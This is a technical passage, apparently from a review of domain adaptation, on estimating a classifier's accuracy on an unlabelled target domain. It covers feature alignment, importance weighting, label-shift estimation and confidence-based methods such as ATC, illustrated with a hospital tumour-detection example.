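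Experiments suggest that the conflict matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers among three sets of digit images with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source training accuracy kept improving. This pattern fits the theorem, but other causes of overtraining could also produce it.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by varying the class frequencies. They built 100 transfer tasks from two digit collections by keeping different subsets of the classes, and compared DANN with a version that reweights the source classes to match their estimated target frequencies. The reweighted version did better on all 100 tasks, by 6.55 points on average, and its advantage grew with the difference in class frequencies between the domains. On VisDA, where the source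 images are synthetic and the target images are real, ordinary DANN beat the source-only model by 13.5 points. After the researchers removed 70% of the source examples from half the classes, that advantage fell to 3.8 points.

Even these figures overstate DANN's accuracy. For each run, the experimenters reported the best target accuracy reached during training, because DANN's accuracy fell later. A hospital without target labels wouldn't know when to stop training, and the feature distance would be a poor guide, since continued training is meant to reduce it.

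Johansson and colleagues kept a complete set of digits as the source and removed more and more digits from the target. DANN got steadily worse, although the source data included every kind of target image. They then froze DANN's features and retrained only the final classifier, using target labels. The retrained model did almost as well as one trained entirely on labelled target data. In this case, the aligned features still contained the information needed to classify target images, but the classifier trained on the source didn't use it correctly.

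### Aligning one class at a time

A natural remedy is to match the two domains' features within each class, tumour with tumour and normal with normal, while letting the class frequencies differ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the resulting condition generalised label shift. If it holds, the classifier has the same error rate on each class in both domains, so its target error can't exceed its highest per-class error on the source. Under this condition, if a hospital's classifier misses 5% of source tumours and wrongly flags 3% of normal source patches, its target error is at most 5%.

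But checking this condition requires target labels, so current methods usually substitute the model's own predictions. *CPDA* (2026), which adapts models for time series, estimates the target's class frequencies from soft pseudo-labels and then measures a separate MMD for each class. If a hospital used such a distance as a check, errors in the pseudo-labels could make the result unreliable. In the example where the target inputs became x − 1, the classifier labels every target feature above ½ as class 1. Those features are spread evenly between ½ and 1, exactly like the source features of class 1, so the class-by-class distance is zero even though every pseudo-label is wrong.

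Recent papers acknowledge that alignment may not help on the target domain. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025), on counting objects in images, states that its main result on conditional alignment does not by itself guarantee lower target error. According to the paper, an improvement can be expected only if the best joint error within each group does not rise. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) added a term that aligns class prototypes, or typical features for each class, on five tasks. The term helped on two, made little difference on two and hurt on one. Changes in mean average precision, a score for how well a model ranks the right images for each class, ranged from a gain of 4.70 points to a loss of 1.44. A measure of prototype agreement tracked whether the term helped or hurt, but computing it required the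 true target labels.

Researchers also plot the features in two dimensions and look for tidy, separate clusters. *COSMO* (2026) warns against treating either such a plot or a single clustering statistic as a substitute for accuracy. It compared several adapted models on 4,365 target images in 65 classes, using a statistic that measures how distinct the classes are in the features. One competing method scored high on the statistic but had lower accuracy, and *COSMO*'s own method was more accurate than another competitor without having the highest score.

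### Turning distance into an accuracy estimate

In theory, the target error can be high even when the distance between the domains is small, but the two might still be correlated in practice. Someone with several labelled domains can check this by measuring distance and error on each one and fitting a line, then use the line to estimate the error on a new domain.

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tried this on text. They trained sentiment classifiers on reviews from 23 domains, such as different kinds of Amazon product, and tested each on all the others, which gave 506 shifts. For each classifier and new domain, they fitted a line to the accuracy drops on the remaining labelled domains. They did the same for part-of-speech tagging, with eight domains and 56 shifts. The baseline always predicted the average drop. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

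| Basis of the prediction | Sentiment | Tagging | Sentiment with domain tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| Proxy A-distance on the text | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| Proxy A-distance on the model's features | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |

For sentiment, using the distance between features to predict the performance drop cut the prediction error by more than half, and the largest error was 4.64 points. Three labelled domains were enough to reach an error described in the paper as acceptable. For tagging, the drops hardly varied, so guessing the average drop was almost as good.

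The last column comes from a stress test in which Elsahar and Gallé added a tag to the start of every review, identifying it as source or target. The tags were unrelated to sentiment, but they made the domains trivial to tell apart, and both distances became useless. Features from deeper networks were less affected, perhaps because the tag had little influence on their upper layers. Predictions based on the model's confidence hardly changed. A scanner that prints its name in the corner of each slide might cause the same problem.

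Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, created many labelled domains from existing labelled images. They replaced the backgrounds and applied random combinations of changes such as rotation and brightness, producing 3,000 labelled sets of digits and 1,600 of everyday objects. Across these sets, the Fréchet distance from the training data had a rank correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy.

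The relationship was weaker on five real test sets. A line fitted to the altered digits predicted 26.3% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, and the true accuracy was 25.5%. On scanned handwritten digits, it predicted 50.1%, and the true accuracy was 64.1%. For the object photographs in Caltech, the prediction was 79.8% and the true accuracy was 93.4%. Those photographs have plain backgrounds, which makes them unlike the training images but easy to classify. A neural network that also received the feature means and a summary of the covariances did better, with a typical error of 1.5 points on digits and 3.0 on objects.

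Deng and Zheng say that their method assumes the altered sets can approximate real variation. If a test set had entirely different classes, the method would still produce an accuracy estimate, but it would be wrong. A hospital could easily imitate a darker stain, but would find it harder to imitate a tumour subtype that no source hospital had seen.

Both studies used models that had not been adapted to the target. A line fitted to those models would be misleading for an aligned model, because alignment training reduces the distance directly. When the distance is near zero, the line predicts almost no loss of accuracy, whichever of the two maps the network has learned. To calibrate the line for aligned models, the hospital would have to adapt a model to each of its labelled domains with the labels hidden, then measure each model's distance and accuracy. Even then, the distances might all be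 too small to distinguish good adaptations from bad ones.

Measuring the distance before adaptation avoids this problem. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, measured distances in the features of pretrained networks and compared them with the average published accuracy of many adaptation methods on four image benchmarks. Smaller distances did not reliably go with higher accuracy. The correlation between closeness and accuracy was 0.04 for the proxy A-distance and 0.37 for MMD. With one network, all six transfers in the Office-31 benchmark had a proxy A-distance of 2.00, while average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100%.

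These distances are also the same in both directions, but how well a model transfers depends on the direction. On Office-31, average accuracy with ResNet-50, a standard network, was 91.9% from Amazon to webcam images and 70.6% from webcam to Amazon images.

The pooled correlations mix different networks, which may make distance look like a worse predictor of accuracy than it is. With ResNet-50 alone, the proxy A-distance had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on the Office-Home benchmark, but a slightly negative one on ImageCLEF. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) similarly found that when only the target domain changed, domain distances predicted relative transfer performance better than scores designed for the purpose. Distance was weakly related to accuracy in *Brain foundation model-guided source-selective domain adaptation for cross-subject EEG decoding*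 (2025), which moved models from one person's brain recordings to another's. For a fixed source person, distance had a rank correlation of −0.28 with accuracy before adaptation on one dataset, and a weaker one on a second.

Diniz and colleagues propose a score that takes the classes into account. For each target example, they find the distances d₁ and d₂ to the nearest and second-nearest source class centres, then average (d₂ − d₁)/d₂ over the examples. An example at distances 0.4 and 0.5 contributes 0.2. The score's overall correlation with accuracy after adaptation was 0.83, but only 0.44 on ImageCLEF, where many pictures contain several objects and the nearest class is often the wrong one. The score looks useful for choosing a source domain or a pretrained network, but it uses features from before adaptation, so its value is the same whether adaptation succeeds or fails.

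### Reading a large gap and a small one

A large gap after alignment training means that the training has not met its objective. The classifier may still be accurate, because the difference could lie in something irrelevant, like the tags on the reviews. When class frequencies differ, even a perfect classifier must leave some gap. If 50% of the source patches and 90% of the target patches show tumour, a domain classifier could reach 30% error using only the perfect classifier's predictions, so the proxy A-distance would be at least 0.8. The hospital can look at the patches that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as new. Differences only in scanner markings are less concerning than unfamiliar tissue.

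A small gap between the domains means different things depending on how the model was trained. For a source-only model, it is mildly reassuring, because the new slides resemble the old ones in features that were not trained to match. The labelling rule could still have changed, or the features could omit something that matters at the new hospital. For an aligned model, a small gap mostly confirms that training made the features match, and target accuracy could still be high or low.

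If the hospital knows that its class frequencies have changed, a small gap between the domains is a bad sign. For example, if it knows that 90% of its target patches are tumour, it can reject a classifier that predicts tumour for only 50% of them, without labelling any patches.

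## Can labelled source examples be reweighted to estimate target error?

Importance weighting estimates target error by counting the classifier's errors more heavily on the kinds of source patches that are more common at the new hospital than in the source data. It uses the difference between the domains patch by patch, whereas a distance reduces that difference to a single number.

Under covariate shift, the classifier has the same chance of mislabelling a given input x in both domains. If err(x) is that chance, then

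target error = Σ p_t(x) err(x) = Σ p_s(x) w(x) err(x), where w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x).

The last sum is an average over source inputs, so labelled source patches are enough to estimate it. The hospital scores each held-out patch 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if not, multiplies the score by the weight w, and averages the results. In the earlier one-feature example, x = 1 in 55% of source patches and 76% of target patches, so patches with x = 1 get a weight of 0.76/0.55 = 1.38 and the others get 0.24/0.45 = 0.53. False alarms (x = 1) make up 10% of source patches and missed tumours (x = 0) make up 5%, so the estimated target error is 10% × 1.38 + 5% × 0.53 = 16.5%. This is the same as the earlier covariate-shift answer, and it still depends on an assumption that can't be tested with unlabelled data.

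Nobody knows these densities for images, but a domain classifier can estimate their ratio. If it gives a patch probability d of coming from the target, and its training set had n_s source and n_t target patches, the weight is

w = (n_s / n_t) × d / (1 − d).

With equal numbers of source and target patches, a source patch that the domain classifier gives a 20% probability of being from the target domain gets a weight of 0.25, and one given 90% gets a weight of 9. Large weights are very sensitive to this probability. The weight is 49 at 98% and 99 at 99%, so a slightly overconfident classifier can double a patch's influence.

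The source must also cover every possible target input. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) lists this as an assumption of the method, alongside covariate shift. If 30% of the new hospital's patches look like nothing in the source, there are no labelled patches to weight up in their place, and the estimate leaves out any errors on them. The true weights then average 0.7 over the source instead of 1, which is a useful warning sign.

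Reweighting can fail because of a feature that has no effect on the classifier's performance. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes such a feature, which lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. Every source example gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the true value. A scanner name printed on the images could cause the same failure.

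### When ten patches decide the estimate

Suppose the source does cover the target, but thinly. Of 1,000 labelled source patches, 990 have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 50.5. The weights average 1, as they should, but the ten patches stand in for half of the target. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 25,750 ≈ 39.

An error on one of the ten patches moves the estimate by about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for an error on one of the other 990. If the classifier gets 10% of every kind of patch wrong, the estimate has a standard error of 4.8 points, the same as an estimate from 39 labelled target patches. Collecting more unlabelled slides from the new hospital would make the weights more accurate, but only ten labelled examples would still represent half of its patches.

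Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, also warn that a few large ratios can greatly inflate the variance. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), the variance tends to rise with the number of features, and may rise sharply.

The standard remedies shrink the large weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where a power of 0 gives the unweighted source error. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces each weight w with the relative density ratio, w / (αw + 1 − α), which cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the weight of 50.5 falls to 8.5, the weight of 0.5 hardly changes, and the effective sample size rises from 39 to 369.

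Both remedies were designed for training, where it is often worth accepting some bias to gain stability, but they are riskier for evaluation. Shrinking the weights makes the estimate steadier by reducing the influence of the least familiar patches. In this example, the ten unusual patches now carry 14% of the total weight instead of half. If the classifier gets 40% of such patches wrong and 2% of the rest, the target error is 21%, but the shrunken weights give an estimate of about 7%.

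The same weights can help choose between models. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the source data and tests on the rest, gives heavily biased scores under covariate shift, according to *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each left-out example's loss by its weight. In theory this makes the score almost unbiased, but it does not limit the variance.

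### Weights from the adapted features

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2019) presents Deep Embedded Validation, which computes the weights from features instead of images. Alignment training makes source and target features more alike, so the weights are less extreme and the source is more likely to cover the target. The method splits the labelled source data into a training part and a validation part. After adaptation, a small domain classifier learns to tell the training part's features from the target's, and its output provides weights for the validation part.

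They also reduce the variance with a control variate, a correction based on a quantity whose true average is known. Here it is the weight, which should average 1. With ℓ as the loss on an example, the estimate is

mean(wℓ) + η (mean(w) − 1), where η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w).

If the validation sample contained twelve of the heavily weighted patches instead of ten, the average weight would be 1.1. These patches would be over-represented, so if they also contributed most of the weighted loss, the correction would lower the estimate. When the correlation between weight and weighted loss is 0.8, the correction removes 64% of the estimate's variance.

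You et al. trained models with different settings and used each rule to choose one. The table gives the chosen models' target accuracy in per cent. The last column uses the target labels to choose the best model, so it shows the highest accuracy any rule could achieve.

| Benchmark and adaptation method | Lowest source error | Importance-weighted validation | Deep Embedded Validation | Target labels |
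|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, MCD | 66.4 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Office-31, CDAN | 82.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Office-31 with fewer target classes, PADA | 87.2 | 89.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Digits, GTA | 85.2 | – | 94.2 | 94.5 |

Importance-weighted validation used features from a pretrained network that had not been adapted. On VisDA the domains were far apart in those features, which made the weights unstable and led to a worse choice of model than ignoring the shift. Deep Embedded Validation came close to the best possible choice each time. On VisDA it reached 70.2% even without the control variate, so most of the gain came from the adapted features. These results show how well each method chose a model, but they don't test its error estimates.

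The argument that the estimate is unbiased repeats the covariate-shift derivation with features in place of inputs, so it requires the label probabilities *given the features* to be the same in both domains. Adaptation can break this condition. In the earlier construction, where the features match perfectly but the classes are swapped, every weight is 1, so the control variate makes no correction. Deep Embedded Validation therefore estimates a target error of 0%, the same as the source error, when the true target error is 100%. Weights on the original inputs would at least have revealed a problem, since the two domains don't overlap and every source weight would be zero.

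The same failure can occur even when the domains overlap. In the earlier square of stain colour and cell crowding, crowding alone determines the label. Suppose 90% of source patches lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters and 10% in the other two, with the proportions reversed in the target. A network that keeps only colour misclassifies 10% of source patches and 90% of target patches. Colour has the same distribution in both domains, so weights based on it are all 1 and the estimated target error is 10%. Weights based on both colour and crowding are 9 for the misclassified patches and 1/9 for the rest, which gives the correct estimate of 90%.

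Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that weights on the original inputs remain valid whatever features the network uses, while weights on the features are valid if the features keep everything in the input that helps predict the label. They also prove that, under covariate shift and with full overlap, features that keep all of this information in the source also keep it in the target.

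That makes a partial check possible with source labels alone. The hospital could train one classifier on the features and another on the features plus the original patch, then see whether the second is more accurate. In the square, adding crowding would raise source accuracy from 90% to 100% and reveal the loss. But the check needs overlap, which the original version of the square lacked. Colour alone was already 100% accurate on the source there, so adding crowding could not have revealed the loss.

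Using the original images throughout would avoid the problem, but they have too many dimensions. Jiao and colleagues give an upper bound on how far a classifier trained with estimated weights falls short of the best one. For functions of moderate smoothness (β = 2 in their notation), halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data with four features and 2⁵² times as much with 100, and a Camelyon17 patch has 27,648 colour values. Valid weights for images are therefore too unstable to use, and the more stable alternative may no longer be valid after adaptation.

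### Reweighting by class

If the hospital assumes label shift instead, it needs only one weight per class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the classifier suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the true rate.

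Under label shift, the classifier detects the same share of pneumonia cases as before and wrongly flags the same share of healthy patients. Labelled source data give both rates. Suppose they are 70% and 0.03%. If π is the new share of patients with pneumonia, then 0.7π + 0.0003(1 − π) = 0.05, so π is 7.1%. With more classes, this becomes a set of linear equations,

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j),

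where q(ŷ = i) is the share of target examples that the classifier assigns to class i, and the p(ŷ = i | y = j) come from its confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true classes on the source. The solution gives the target class frequencies q(y = j). Dividing these by the source frequencies gives the class weights.

This calculation put the tumour share at 80% in the one-feature example. Tumour patches therefore get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and normal patches get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With these weights, the missed tumours and false alarms give an estimated target error of 5% × 1.6 + 10% × 0.4 = 12.0%, as before.

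Besides label shift, the method requires that every target class occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the classifier labels tumour patches "tumour" at a different rate from normal ones. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but sampling noise is magnified more as the two rates get closer. If the classifier labels 90% of tumour patches and 20% of normal patches "tumour", a one-point error in the predicted tumour share shifts the estimated true share by 1.4 points. The same error shifts the estimate by ten points if the rates are 55% and 45%.

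The confusion-matrix method uses only the predicted classes. A maximum-likelihood method uses the predicted probabilities instead, and chooses the class weights that make the target predictions most likely. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, found that its mean squared error could be two to ten times lower. However, it needs a calibrated classifier, and ordinary neural networks usually aren't calibrated. Without recalibration, it does worse than the confusion-matrix method. The classifier has to be calibrated only on the source, where the hospital has the labels to do this.

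These class weights can also help estimate quantities other than error. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses them to estimate a model's calibration on the target. These estimates improved when the true class weights replaced the estimated ones, so errors in the weights still limited the accuracy of the calibration estimates.

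A more serious risk is that the classifier's error rates change at the new hospital. Suppose both hospitals have balanced classes, but the new stain causes the classifier to detect only 60% of tumours there instead of 90%. It still wrongly flags 20% of normal patches, so it calls 40% of all patches tumour. Solving the equation with the source error rates then gives a tumour share of 29% instead of the true 50%, and an estimated error of 17%, although the true error is 30%. Under the label-shift assumption, this classifier's estimated error always lies between 10% and 20%, its source error rates on the two classes. Adaptation can also change the error rates on the target, even when the source confusion matrix is excellent. In the swapped-classes example, the source confusion matrix is perfect and the predicted classes are balanced, so the method again estimates 0% error.

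### Choosing which differences to correct

Someone who knows what has changed between source and target can reweight the source examples on that alone. In Mandoline, the user writes simple yes-or-no rules, called slices, and the method reweights the source examples until the slices are as common as in the target. Chen and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of face photographs, after raising the share of blurry images from 1% in the source to 30% in the target. Their ResNet-50 classifiers were 97.5% accurate on sharp images and 91% on blurry ones. With "blurry" as the only slice, Mandoline's accuracy estimates were off by 0.16 percentage points on average, compared with 0.53 for domain-classifier weights and 1.74 for the unweighted source accuracy.

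The slices don't always help. When Chen and colleagues changed how often online comments mentioned particular groups of people, domain-classifier weights were off by 0.03 points and Mandoline by 0.12. In a harder test, they moved eight language models from SNLI to MNLI, which covers many more kinds of text. Both are collections of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The slices here were the model's predicted class and the entropy of its prediction. Mandoline's error averaged 3.6 points, with a maximum of 5.9, while the error from domain-classifier weights averaged 5.5, with a maximum of 17.9.

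Mandoline's remaining bias comes from relevant changes that its slices don't capture. In the hardest experiment, a single slice left an average error of 16.9 points. Three more slices reduced it to 5.9, and adding the domain classifier's output as another slice reduced it to 0.6. But Chen and colleagues had moved 1% of the labelled target data into the source to make the problem solvable, so this result needed some target labels.

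Slices based on entropy are a poor choice for an adapted model. Entropy minimisation can make the model confident about target patches it misclassifies, and Mandoline would then match those patches with confident source patches, most of which the classifier gets right. Tissue type or the patient's age would be safer, because adaptation can't change them.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, automate the choice for tabular data. They divide each column, and the model's predictions, into ten bins. Of all the weights that give every bin the same share as in the target, they choose the set closest to equal weighting. This keeps the variance down, and each weight has the form

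λ_i ∝ exp(ξ · Φ(x_i)),

where Φ(x_i) records which bins example i falls into and ξ is a vector with one adjustable number per bin. The method doesn't assume covariate shift. Instead it assumes that some model does well on both the reweighted source and the target, which is the joint-error condition again, and that the bins capture where plausible models disagree. Too crude a summary can miss this. If the source values are −1 and 1 and the target values are −2 and 2, in equal numbers, the means already match although the two sets have no value in common.

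Amoukou and colleagues compared the method with domain-classifier weights on three kinds of shift. They measured a model's error as the average gap between its predicted probability and the true label. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true target error for shifts that did serious harm.

| What changed | Rise in true error | Entropic Projection Alignment | Domain-classifier weights |
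|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 11 to 21 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| One feature and the class frequencies | 27 to 34 | 6.4 | 24.9 |
| State and year of US census data | 24 to 34 | 5.5 | 16.7 |

In the second row, domain-classifier weights missed most of the damage, as expected when the covariate shift assumption fails. The new method probably did better because it also matches the model's predictions, whose distribution changes when the class frequencies change. On the single-feature shifts, the new method detected 76.5% of the harmful ones and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 75.7% and 17.1% for domain-classifier weights.

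These tests used decision-tree models trained on the source, with no adaptation before the estimate. An adaptation method that spreads predictions evenly over the classes would change one of the quantities the weights match. Amoukou and colleagues leave images to future work.

### When the recording changes as well as the population

Reweighting assumes that the target is a different mix of the same kinds of example, but a fault in the data can look just like a change in the mix. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If customers listen less, more of them will cancel. If a database error records zero activity for half of them, recorded listening also falls, but nobody's behaviour has changed. Reweighting then gives extra weight to past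 customers who really were inactive and who cancelled more often.

They tested both cases and a mixture, estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When behaviour changed, reweighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change in the score. Reweighting was less accurate than that assumption under the database error, where it was off by 0.16 compared with 0.09, and under the mixture, where it was off by 0.11 compared with 0.06.

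Their solution treats the two causes separately. The method uses system logs to identify which records the fault affected. It reproduces the fault in the labelled reference data, for example by setting activity to zero in the same share of rows, and runs the model on the damaged data. It then reweights the results using only variables the fault did not affect. Leest and colleagues tested this on real datasets with simulated faults. With missing data, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

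| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only | Reproduce fault only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve TableShift datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Customer cancellations | 13.5 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The combined method wasn't always the most accurate. For the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data, it was off by 3.4 points, while assuming no change was off by 2.9. The main tests also assumed that engineers had identified each fault correctly. With four faults at once, the estimates got worse as more of the faults went unidentified. In a twelve-week demonstration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the cancellation rate nearly doubled in one week.

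A new stain or scanner is closer to the database error than to a change in customers' behaviour, because it changes how the same tissue appears. Reweighting would favour the darkest source patches, which may be dark because the tissue is dense. The hospital could instead recolour its labelled source slides to imitate the new stain and run the adapted classifier on them. This would show whether the classifier fails on the new colours, if the imitation is good and the classifier wasn't adapted using the same recoloured slides. It would not detect differences in the tissue itself.

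## Does the model's own confidence reveal its target accuracy?

Reweighting assumes that a classifier makes the same errors on the target as on the source, so it is inaccurate when those errors differ. Another option is to measure the classifier's confidence on the target patches. This requires no labels and no second network, so it is one of the easiest checks to run.

### Averaging the confidence

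The simplest estimate of target accuracy is average confidence, the mean softmax confidence over the target patches. If a classifier has confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 on three patches, its estimated accuracy is 83%. The estimate is exact for a calibrated classifier, but most networks are overconfident on unfamiliar data, so the estimate is usually too high.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction called difference of confidences:

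estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on the source with an average confidence of 94%, and its average confidence on the target is 85%. The average confidence method uses that 85% as its estimate of target accuracy. Difference of confidences subtracts the nine-point drop in confidence from 90% and gives 81%. The 81% estimate is right if the classifier is overconfident by the same four points in both domains.

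Guillory and colleagues tested average confidence and difference of confidences on 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The target sets included sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave an average error of 23 points, compared with 9.2 for average confidence and 7.2 for difference of confidences. The error fell to 5.0 points when they used artificially corrupted photographs to fit a line that predicts the loss of accuracy from the loss of confidence. Lines fitted in the same way to the Fréchet distance and MMD did no better than plain average confidence.

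The fitted line did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Its error there was 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence. The line also helped less with networks trained with artificial distortions, and did not help one of them at all. Their training had made them more robust to the kind of corruption used to fit the line, which probably changed how their confidence related to their accuracy, and adaptation could have a similar effect.

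### Counting the unconfident predictions

Garg and colleagues count predictions instead of averaging them. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out source examples. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 10% of those source examples fall below, so that the share below it equals the error rate.
3. Count the target examples below the same threshold. If 27% of them are, the estimated target accuracy is 73%.

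The method can also use negative entropy instead of confidence. With two classes, both rank the patches in the same order, so the estimate is the same.

The examples below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. Out of 1,000 source patches, 100 fall below it, and the classifier might get 60 of those right. Since it makes 100 errors in total, it must also make 60 errors above the threshold. In general,

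true error − estimated error = share confident but wrong − share unconfident but right.

The threshold makes these two shares equal on the source, and the method assumes that they stay equal on the target.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image collections including ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST, on several datasets from WILDS, and on datasets with new subpopulations. Most of the image classifiers were DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 networks, and the text classifiers used the language model DistilBERT. Before estimating accuracy, they applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class. They chose T so that confidence matched accuracy on held-out source data.

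The mean absolute errors for DenseNet-121, in percentage points, were as follows. The ATC column uses the negative-entropy version.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 4.21 |
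| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 18.26 |

An accuracy estimate that is off by 0.80 points would be good enough for almost any decision about using a model, while one that is off by 18.26 points would be useless for most. The subpopulation sets test classifiers on new varieties of a known class, such as huskies when every dog in the training data was a golden retriever. All three estimates got much worse on these sets, although ATC remained the best.

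Temperature scaling cut the error of the average-confidence estimate on natural ImageNet shifts from 18.13 to 6.02 points. It also cut ATC's error there from 2.06 to 0.80, but raised ATC's error on the corruptions from 2.61 to 4.89. In a two-class task such as tumour detection, temperature scaling doesn't affect ATC because the patches stay in the same order of confidence.

### When the threshold is exact

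Garg and colleagues also analysed a toy model with one useful feature, which always indicates the correct class, and one spurious feature, which only tends to match the correct class. The classifier relies on both features.

For example, suppose the useful feature is cell crowding and the spurious one is stain colour. In tumour patches, crowding is spread evenly between 1 and 5, and colour is either +1 or −1. Normal patches have the same values with the signs reversed. The classifier computes crowding + 2 × colour and predicts tumour if the total is above zero. Its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

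When colour points to the correct class, the classifier is always right, and its total is at least 3 away from zero. When colour is misleading, the total for a tumour patch is crowding minus 2, so the classifier is wrong if crowding is below 2, which happens in 25% of these patches. If colour is misleading in 20% of source patches, the source error is 5%. The threshold that 5% of source patches fall below is then 0.5 away from zero. The patches below it are those with misleading colour and crowding between 1.5 and 2.5. They also make up 25% of the patches with misleading colour, and the classifier gets half of them right.

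If colour misleads in 60% of target patches, the true error is 25% of 60%, or 15%, and the share of predictions below the threshold is also 15%. The estimate stays exact however often colour misleads, because errors and unconfident predictions occur only in the misleading patches and grow at the same rate. Average confidence and difference of confidences fail in this model because the classifier is poorly calibrated.

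The estimate can fail if the useful feature changes. Suppose colour still misleads in 20% of patches, but crowding at the new hospital ranges only from 1 to 2. The classifier then gets every misleading patch wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. Only half of these patches fall below the threshold, so ATC's estimate is 90%. In this example, a milder change, to a range of 1 to 3, would have left the estimate exact. The hospital could not detect this failure from the confidences alone.

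### Adding the spread of predictions

The nuclear norm, which Deng and colleagues used in their 2023 paper, combines confidence with how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. Put the predicted probabilities in a matrix P with one row for each of n examples and one column for each of k classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and dividing it by √(min(n, k) × n) gives a score of at most 1. For a large two-class set, the scores are:

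| Predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| Certain, half in each class | 1.00 |
| Certain, 90% in one class | 0.89 |
| Certain, all in one class | 0.71 |
| 50/50 on every example | 0.50 |

The score is biased towards balanced classes. A perfect classifier gets 1.00 if half the patches are tumour, but 0.89 if 10% are. As with mutual information, a classifier that confidently swaps the two classes on a balanced set also scores 1.00.

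To estimate accuracy from the score, someone has to measure the score on labelled test sets and fit a line, as with domain distances. Deng and colleagues fitted lines over 95 corrupted versions of each image collection and reported R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for. The average R² on ImageNet was 0.979 for the nuclear norm and 0.924 for ATC. On a collection of bird photographs, the averages were 0.989 and 0.727. A high R² means that the test results lie close to the line, but it doesn't measure how far off an estimate would be on a new kind of shift.

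Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve measures. Averaged over four groups of test sets, R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.891 for ATC. ATC was slightly better on one group, which simulated effects such as fog and camera blur in three dimensions. They also used the measures to rank 45 tumour classifiers on Camelyon17. The nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.77 with target accuracy, compared with 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for difference of confidences. Camelyon17's balanced classes suit the nuclear norm, so this result may not hold at a hospital with few tumour patches.

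Deng and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance by making some ImageNet classes rarer than others. The nuclear norm stayed reliable while the rarest class had at least 40% as many examples as the most common one, but became less reliable below that. If 10% of a hospital's patches are tumour, it has only 11% as many tumour patches as normal ones. Average confidence and difference of confidences were reliable at every level of imbalance in this test. If the actual class frequencies are known or can be estimated, Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions with them instead of with an even spread.

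### Matching predictions to expected labels

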